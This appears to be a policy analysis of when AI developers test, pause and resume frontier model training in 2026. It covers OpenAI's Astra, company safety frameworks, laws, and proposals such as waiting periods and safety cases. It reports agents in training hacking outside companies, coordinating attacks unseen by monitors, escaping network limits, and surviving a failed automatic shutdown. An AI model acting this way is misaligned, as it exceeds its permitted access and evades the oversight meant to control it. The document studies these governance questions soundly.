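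The same figures also weaken the argument, though, because limited use would also need a great many sessions to reveal a failure this rare. The failure must also be one that the AI company notices and whose harm it can tolerate. Gioino reports that Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring used on its public versions when they hacked three companies. Two of those companies had not detected anything until Anthropic told them.

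OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. Before August, the company mainly monitored internal use and its most advanced reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. As a result, other agents could coordinate an attack for days during an evaluation, even while staff were using the long-running model under a new and fairly strict monitor.

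Limited use by staff is a good way to find common failures with small consequences, but it doesn't reliably show whether a model will break into a hospital's computer systems. It also can't replace tests during training, because the model must already work well enough for staff to rely on it.

### OpenAI's slowdown and the release of Astra

OpenAI's next difficult case was Astra, which it did intend to release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its internal policy on dangerous abilities. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI based its announcement on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments,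 according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks |
| 7 August | It announces that Astra may have reached the Critical level |
| 18 August | It makes the two-week pause public; its largest planned run remains on hold |
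| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It confirms that Astra is at the Critical level and judges its safeguards good enough for release |
| 20 September | An agent in training reaches the internet without permission |
| 25 September | OpenAI announces another pause |
| 1 October | It resumes training |
| 23 October | It announces that training has resumed |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required some action on Astra. It requires the company to reduce the risks from a Critical model during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". This rule reflects the argument that models can cause harm before release. For models one level below Critical, the decision on safeguards depends on deployment.

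The two-week pause, however, seems to have started before the Astra finding. Kahn dates it to late July, and OpenAI later wrote that it had paused after the Hugging Face incident to make its training systems more secure. In August, the company described its new safeguards to reporters slightly differently, as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause was the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its AI development over safety.

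After the Astra finding, OpenAI also stopped any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began to monitor all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had held back its largest planned run while it trained smaller ones to study the models' behaviour and check the safeguards. This is close to the staged training that Barnes and Hillebrandt had recommended, although OpenAI adopted it only after something had gone wrong.

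OpenAI wrote that the new security had caused "great cost and delays" but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. With a fixed number of chips, those models can do about a sixth less work while monitored. If the two-week pause delayed a release by two weeks, it would cost about $92 million at the $200 million a month assumed earlier. OpenAI could recover some of that by using the chips for other work.

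By 1 September OpenAI was ready to go ahead. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

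These are large improvements, and the second test checks for the failure that led to the break-in. But OpenAI designed that test after the incident, so a good result is stronger evidence that it had fixed a known problem than that no others remained. Astra still complied with 8.5% of the forbidden requests. OpenAI relied on filters and monitoring to stop those, and planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities at first. By November, a version of the model was publicly available as GPT-6.2 Astra.

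### Another escape and another pause

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large run, an agent in training got around its network restrictions while working on an information-search task and sent queries to a public chatbot. The damage was minor, but Kahn notes that this was the first escape OpenAI had reported since it announced its new security measures in August. OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models.

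Detection was much faster in September than in July, when the agents had coordinated for eleven days before an alert exposed them. In September the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. A human reviewer received it three minutes later, according to Qianlong. But Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. OpenAI had announced a rule in August that staff should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

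OpenAI decided to begin a new run rather than restart the affected one. The new run would have more measures to keep the model to its assigned task, although the old run had already penalised this kind of escape. OpenAI gave up training it had paid for because of an incident that had done little harm. The cost depends on how far the run had got.

Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the strengthened environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. They also found one in Brotli, a compression tool widely used in web software. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the new setup and covers tests of whether agents could escape, reach the internet or communicate across tasks that should be separate.

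In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different safeguards for each stage of a model's life. The company relies on isolated environments during research. When staff begin to use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely, and for the public version the company adds protection against misuse. OpenAI's main published safeguards had previously been those for release.

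Outsiders have confirmed only part of this work. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards in use. BNN Bloomberg reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

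### The pauses and the incentive argument

These cases show that a company may stop training even after spending heavily on it, contrary to a crude version of the incentive argument. OpenAI interrupted expensive training twice, postponed its largest run and abandoned another. Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

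A more careful version of the argument is fairly convincing. In the earlier worked example, a company stops when the loss it expects from going ahead exceeds what it still has to gain. A public break-in raises that expected loss sharply. By late July, customers, officials and the victims were watching OpenAI, and both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Under those conditions, a company that cared only about profit might well have paused for two weeks.

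In late May, when an OpenAI team first saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, there was no public damage and training continued. OpenAI says the relevant people didn't understand what was happening, which is plausible. Nothing suggests that managers knowingly ignored a warning, but commercial pressure can also work less directly, by leaving staff too little time to find out what a strange result means.

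Astra is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the model had caused any known harm. It found the danger before training ended and used the time to build safeguards, as Barnes had hoped an early check would allow. But the release was never seriously in doubt. By 10 August OpenAI was already saying that it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The company accepted a delay of some weeks and a higher running cost, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the model.

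Competition affected the pauses too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, the day after OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic held that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require one. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused too. Each company has an interest in looking more careful than its rival, which may encourage some restraint, but also in not falling behind. By then, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Both companies endorsed the letter, though Axios wrote that "neither is stopping".

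Nobody outside the companies could have ordered these pauses or stopped the companies from ending them early. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### When a paused run may resume

Rules for when a company should stop are easier to find than rules for when it may start again. OpenAI's framework describes the Critical level in some detail but is much vaguer about how development resumes. The company halts development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, which it has not published. OpenAI's leadership decides on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Even if all of them followed the procedure faithfully, outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards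 were adequate.

OpenAI was also changing its rules while applying them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and, in the same announcement, judged the safeguards sufficient for release. That judgement may have been right, but nobody could compare it with a requirement written beforehand. The same is true of OpenAI's earlier decision to restore staff access to the long-running model.

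The escape in September suggests that this is more than a formality. OpenAI had restarted its large run after meeting its own security requirements, which left a gap in the network restrictions. Before the next restart, it said it would confirm that the gap was closed and do more adversarial testing of the whole system. These conditions are more specific, and an outsider could check whether the gap was closed. However, the testing has no pass mark, and the public didn't learn that training had resumed until three weeks later.

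A fixed standard also has drawbacks. Before the October restart, OpenAI's agents found flaws that nobody had known about, so a checklist written in July would have omitted them. A company could also meet a numerical standard and still face escapes. If it had to show that 10,000 attempted escapes all failed before resuming, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, and a training run with a million similar attempts might then contain 300 escapes. The number should be much lower in ordinary training, where most agents are not trying to escape, but a clean test alone would not justify turning off the monitoring.

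A workable standard would probably set out a procedure instead, specifying how much effort goes into attacking the test environment, how quickly a shutdown must work, who outside the company verifies the fixes, and when the company must announce that it has resumed. In 2026, for example, a requirement to demonstrate the automatic shutdown before restarting might have revealed the fault that let the September run continue.

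OpenAI now argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It has also promised to advocate international standards for "determining when and how development should slow or stop".

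## What company policies, laws and proposals say about when to test

Written rules about testing usually tie it to an event or a time interval. A company may have to test a model before starting a training run, each time the run has used a set amount of computation, every few months, before staff begin to use the model, or before the public does. This choice largely determines how much the company has spent, and whether anyone has been using the model, by the time it gets the results.

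METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found that they typically called for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. The early policies spaced the tests during training by the amount of computing power used.

### Tests at set increases in computing power

OpenAI's early rule was to run dangerous-capability evaluations at least every time effective compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI would first train a copy of the model further to bring out its dangerous abilities, then test it with and without safeguards. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set the interval at a fourfold increase. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for testing at every sixfold increase.

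Suppose a company plans a training run with 16 times the effective compute of the last model it tested, and keeps the same training method throughout.

| Interval | Number of tests | Share of the run complete at each test |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | Four | 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% |
| Fourfold | Two | 25% and 100% |
| Sixfold | One | 37.5% |

In the earlier worked example, a company that expected to lose $2.5 billion from releasing its model would stop only if it learned of the danger before it had spent half its budget. The company would get two tests before that point with the twofold interval and one with each of the longer intervals. In a smaller run, the longer intervals can leave it with no test in time. If the new run uses ten times as much computation as the last model did, the sixfold test comes after 60% of the computation, which is too late. If it uses five times as much, the sixfold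 rule requires no test.

*A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred OpenAI's shorter interval because abilities can emerge quickly. Earlier research found that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. A company that tested after every sixfold increase could find no trace of such an ability in one test and find it fully developed in the next.

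Testing more often can also make each test worse. Anthropic's first policy also required a round of evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". That was reasonable, since a rushed test that misses an ability gives false reassurance. But METR's time horizon used to grow by a factor of about 1.8 in six months, and at the 2026 pace it grows by a factor of about 3.3, so models can now improve much more between tests.

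The 2024 review also found that, in one area, Anthropic's tests were not designed to establish the safety margin its policy had called for. Under that policy, the company was supposed to be able to increase effective compute sixfold after a reassuring test without reaching the dangerous level. Anthropic could not predict abilities confidently enough to establish this margin, so it relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. A company can therefore test on schedule and still not know how far it can safely train before the next test. Some of Anthropic's evaluations also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step.

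### What Anthropic's policy requires now

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of with each model. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It also does so within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or from automating research.

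Those 30 days begin when Anthropic reaches its conclusion about the model, which may be well after staff start using it. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic has to explain its decision to deploy such a model internally and assess whether that decision still looks reasonable, but by then staff will have been using the model for weeks or months.

The internal trigger also leaves out chemical and biological weapons. If Anthropic kept a model in-house that could help people make such weapons, this ability alone would not oblige the company to publish an analysis. The omission makes some sense because customers can't misuse a model they can't reach, but the model could still be stolen.

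The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also says the old policy included a commitment to pause development.

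Anthropic's main reason was competition. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

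Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It was in a "zone of ambiguity", where its models passed most quick biology tests but slower studies could not settle how dangerous they were. This made it hard to persuade governments or other companies to act when a model neared a threshold. Some of the strictest safeguards also seemed impossible for one company to achieve alone. The think tank RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining those safeguards more loosely, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

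These are serious reasons, and the company was open about them. They also fit the earlier worked example, in which a company keeps its promise to withhold a dangerous model only while it has some reason beyond immediate profit to do so. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would instead rely on arguments that it found reasonable.

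Anthropic clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate, and it did pause some training that summer after its models hacked other companies. The new policy also includes commitments that apply only when Anthropic can be confident that relevant competitors are taking the same precautions. But the old promise would have helped most when competitors were pressing ahead and the company was tempted to follow.

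Anthropic mostly enforces its policy internally. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each Risk Report. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other developers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. The policy requires an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a model past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and omits important information from its public version. Reviewers can publish their criticism but cannot stop a training run.

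### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI divides its rules between two documents. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 explains how the company meets its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The Preparedness Framework contains the rule about reducing risks during development, which applies only to models at the Critical level.

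Google DeepMind previously reviewed safety cases before external launches. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The timing of the review for those models now depends on when heavy internal use starts, which is after training but before much of the harm an unreleased model might do.

### What the law requires

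Governments in Europe, California and New York have turned parts of these voluntary policies into law. All three require the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

| Rules | When a company must act | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the legal threshold; run lighter tests during development; complete a full assessment before the model goes on the market | The Commission's AI Office, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
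| California's SB 53 | Publish a report by the time of release; send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The state attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Follow a published framework; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours | The state attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

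The European code comes closest to requiring tests during training. Companies that sign it agree to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated question sets, throughout a model's life. They choose when to run them, at points defined by "time, training compute, development stages" or similar measures. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the binding Act. The lighter tests don't have to meet the code's standards for a full evaluation, so a company could comply fully by running quick tests at long intervals.

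The Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market. A model that a company uses only in-house may fall outside it, and OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

California deals with internal use more directly. A large developer's framework must explain how it reviews risks when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The developer must follow that framework, so the attorney general can penalise it for breaking a promise published there. This gives outsiders some power over decisions made before release, but it also gives the company a reason to promise little. Anthropic and OpenAI put their legal commitments in documents separate from their main safety policies, which makes the promises in those policies harder to enforce.

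California's penalty is also small. At the $200 million a month assumed earlier for a delayed release, less than four hours of delay would cost $1 million. A European fine could be large enough to affect the decision. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion, more than the cost of the whole training run in the worked example.

None of these laws requires a company to get permission before it trains a model. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* argues that policymakers should consider rules that apply before development begins, partly because some dangerous abilities become apparent only in use. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in applying its law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

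### Government testing

No general rule requires companies to give the US and British government institutes access to their models. This is why Anthropic could decline to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the British institute, and why a White House request about the order of testing could cause confusion.

The US government's most forceful intervention in 2026 came after release, when an export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials dealt with products already on sale by using a law meant to control exports. An explicit power to examine models earlier would at least give companies some warning of what the government expects.

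The White House has since encouraged earlier access without requiring it. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. These evaluators can examine a model during training, but an accord of this kind gives them no authority to stop the training.

### Safety documents before reinforcement learning

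*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments for deploying a system in a particular context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments consider using them to check whether companies comply with future regulation. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed using safety cases for training as well as deployment.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The paper appeared eight days after one of the company's agents reached the internet during training. The documents would cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how well the test environment contains the model, and how quickly monitors would detect a problem.

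*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing the safety case for a training run. Someone outside the team that wrote the case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, which includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond to the report. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice-president of research, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert, training pauses automatically. If someone discovers a new flaw that could invalidate the case, the company has to start a plan for pausing every affected run.

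The individual veto could substantially raise the chance of blocking a dangerous run. Suppose each of three leaders has a 30% chance of objecting to such a run. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one objects is 66%, compared with 22% for a majority. A veto also stops more safe runs. If each leader had a 5% chance of objecting by mistake, 14% of safe runs would be stopped. In practice, the leaders share information, colleagues and an interest in the company's success, so their decisions are not independent and the benefit is smaller.

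The automatic pause makes it easier to stop work. Normally, somebody worried about an alert has to persuade managers to interrupt expensive work. Under this rule, the work stops unless somebody responds, so the people who want to continue have to deal with the alert. This depends on the pause working, and in the September escape the automatic shutdown had failed.

The guidelines apply before release, but reinforcement learning normally follows pretraining, when much of the money has already been spent. If pretraining has used three-quarters of the budget, the profit-seeking company in the worked example would continue despite a warning of a $2.5 billion loss. The company also still makes the decision, although OpenAI wants its internal oversight bodies to see the safety case and auditors to have enough access to check it. OpenAI was still introducing the guidelines when it published them,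 and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It admitted that AI developers would struggle to match the rigour of safety cases for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because models behave in hard-to-predict ways at each new level of ability.

### Shared thresholds

On 30 November OpenAI called for rules that several companies would follow together. Its *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) argues for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and at each threshold developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before going further.

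OpenAI suggested using pretraining loss, alongside other tests, to decide when a model reaches a threshold. Such a threshold could require a decision while much of the training budget is still unspent. But most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from post-training, so a threshold based on pretraining loss alone would have missed it.

A shared rule would also reduce the cost of stopping. In the worked example, a company without a new model would lose $0.5 billion of existing business to a competitor. If the competitor had to stop at the same threshold, the company would keep that business, but it would not recover the money already spent on training.

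*Coordinated Pausing* had earlier proposed a way for developers to stop together. If a model failed a dangerous-capability evaluation, its developer would pause certain work, and other developers would hear about the result and pause related work too. They would resume only after analysing the danger and putting precautions in place. Under that scheme, a failed evaluation at one company would trigger the pause, whereas OpenAI's proposal would require every company to demonstrate its safeguards on reaching an agreed level.

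OpenAI's proposal for shared safety checks leaves out the parts that would make companies accountable. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) says the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it, although the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. It also asks who would review the evidence and who could order a pause. Downes thought the proposal amounted to "saying there are no limits". That may be too harsh for an opening proposal, but a company could agree to the current version without changing its plans.

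### Amodei's principles for legislation

On the same day, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for US legislation with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and government involvement in setting the overall pace of frontier development. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main provisions.

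Under one proposal, companies would have to assess risks "each time they commence training or internal deployment of a new frontier model". Government agencies, or organisations they license, would also test the models. The government could block a public release, internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. It would have to follow a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

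This would address the incentive argument more fully than any current US law, because the first assessment would come before the company had paid for the run, and the final decision could rest with officials who had no stake in the product. It also goes further than Anthropic's own July policy, which doesn't require a published risk assessment at the start of each run. The difference follows from Anthropic's reasons for rewriting that policy in February. A legal duty would also apply to its American competitors, so obeying it would not put Anthropic behind them.

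To block a training run before it starts, officials would have to judge a model that does not yet exist. They would depend on the kind of forecast that METR and OpenAI's own figures have shown can go badly wrong. Lifland supports the power to block runs but doubts that a procedure can remove disputed judgement calls, because no one can currently measure these risks well. He still prefers that power to leaving companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

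Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, and rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland's main objection is that making the risks that small would take many years of slower development, longer than the US lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. They disagree largely about how hard the safety problem is. If two more years of research would solve it, a domestic law might be enough, but if it needs ten, the US would probably lose its lead under such a law before the work was finished.

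The political prospects are uncertain. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports that Amodei's call for regulation got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects Democratic control of Congress from January 2027 to improve the chances of a bill, although the White House might resist it.

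### A fixed wait before internal use

Another group of proposals would set a minimum time between producing a model and using it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 11 November, proposes a simple version. A developer would save checkpoints throughout training and send an auditor a *hash* of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights. Staff could then use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90 as models developed problems that take longer to find.

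The rule would cover a family of models as soon as one of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Developers could keep training during the wait. annawang considered blocking further training too, but rejected this because it would give developers a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could allow a particular checkpoint to be used early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

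A fixed wait removes one source of pressure on testers. Normally, every day they save brings the launch closer, as it did with GPT-4o. If staff can't use the model for 14 days, finishing the tests in three doesn't let the company use it any sooner. The wait also disrupts work less than it may seem to, since staff can keep using the previous checkpoint. With a 10-day wait and a new checkpoint every day, they would always use a model 10 days behind the newest.

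The auditor in this scheme can verify the date but can't judge the quality of the tests from it. A company could file the hash, run a few automated evaluations and wait. The exemption for safety testing is another weakness, because it would have allowed, from the first day, the cybersecurity evaluation in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The rule would also have allowed the training during which the September escape happened. A waiting period protects against careless use by staff, but protecting against those incidents required secure test environments.

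Amodei's speed limit is a narrower version. For 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, though it could use the model for other things. The aim is to keep *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build their successors with little human involvement, from moving faster than people can follow. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Sixty days would be just long enough for the eight weeks of practical work in the 2025 laboratory trial, if the team and participants were ready on the first day. Fourteen days would be long enough for many recent outside evaluations.

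Two analyses estimate how much these waits would slow AI development overall. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Length of wait | Lifland: delay to full automation of AI research | Lifland: delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's analysis) | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

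*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model built by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so the two sets of results don't confirm each other independently. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is modest because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They conclude that Amodei's plan would not provide the extra year or two he had hoped for. This is a fair criticism of the wait as a way to slow progress, but a 60-day wait could still greatly improve the tests.

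Anthropic has also delayed a pretraining run by six weeks while continuing its other research. Using a model, Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. A delay before a run helps more if the company uses it to prepare safeguards for the model it is about to train.

A rule could instead limit research directly. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare waiting periods with a cap on the share of computing power a company may spend on making its models more capable. They consider the cap about as good or slightly better, but would ideally combine the two, because the cap would slow progress immediately and the wait would have more effect in the long run. A cap avoids arguments about which models count as substantially more capable, but it doesn't set a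 time when anyone has to test a model.

### Only publicly released models in AI research

The last proposal is from Brinton, who suggested in *If it's not safe for the public* on 24 November that companies should use only publicly released models for their internal AI research. Between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones by an average of about five points on a capability index. Brinton wanted to close that gap so that the public could see how far AI had advanced, and thought the rule would cost companies little revenue and still let the United States keep its lead over China.

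Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, combines this with Amodei's waiting period, so that a model would have to be in public use for at least 90 days before it could help build its successor. Patel argues that a company that can't trust its monitoring to catch a customer misusing the model certainly can't trust it to catch a group of agents tampering with the next model's training data. He expects that without such a rule, companies will release less and less of their best work, because preparing a model for the public takes time away from research, new releases might provoke a political backlash, and the first company to reach superintelligence could earn far more than it would from selling today's models.

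The rule would give customers and independent researchers three months to find problems in a model before it could influence its successor. That is far longer than any evaluator in the earlier comparison had before release. Beth Barnes saw the same benefit of outside scrutiny in releasing models that a company can still withdraw. The rule also addresses the warning in *Beware delaying public deployment* about holding back public access while internal development continues.

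However, the rule would also strengthen the incentive to approve a release. In the worked example, a company that could earn $1 billion by using a finished model in-house would release it only if the expected loss, D, was below $2 billion. Suppose all of that $1 billion comes from AI research. If the company may not do that research with an unreleased model, it earns nothing by withholding the model, and the limit rises to $3 billion. A company with a D of $2.5 billion would then release a model it would otherwise have kept in-house. The public would face less risk from secret research but more risk from misuse.

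Patel would let companies take the time to build safeguards first, and would accept a public version with restrictions. Anthropic, for instance, could use Mythos for research only if Fable was also available to the public. The public version might refuse to help with advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors could not use it to catch up during the 90 days. That restriction would make a forced release less dangerous, but it would also prevent outsiders from testing the model on the work the company planned to give it.
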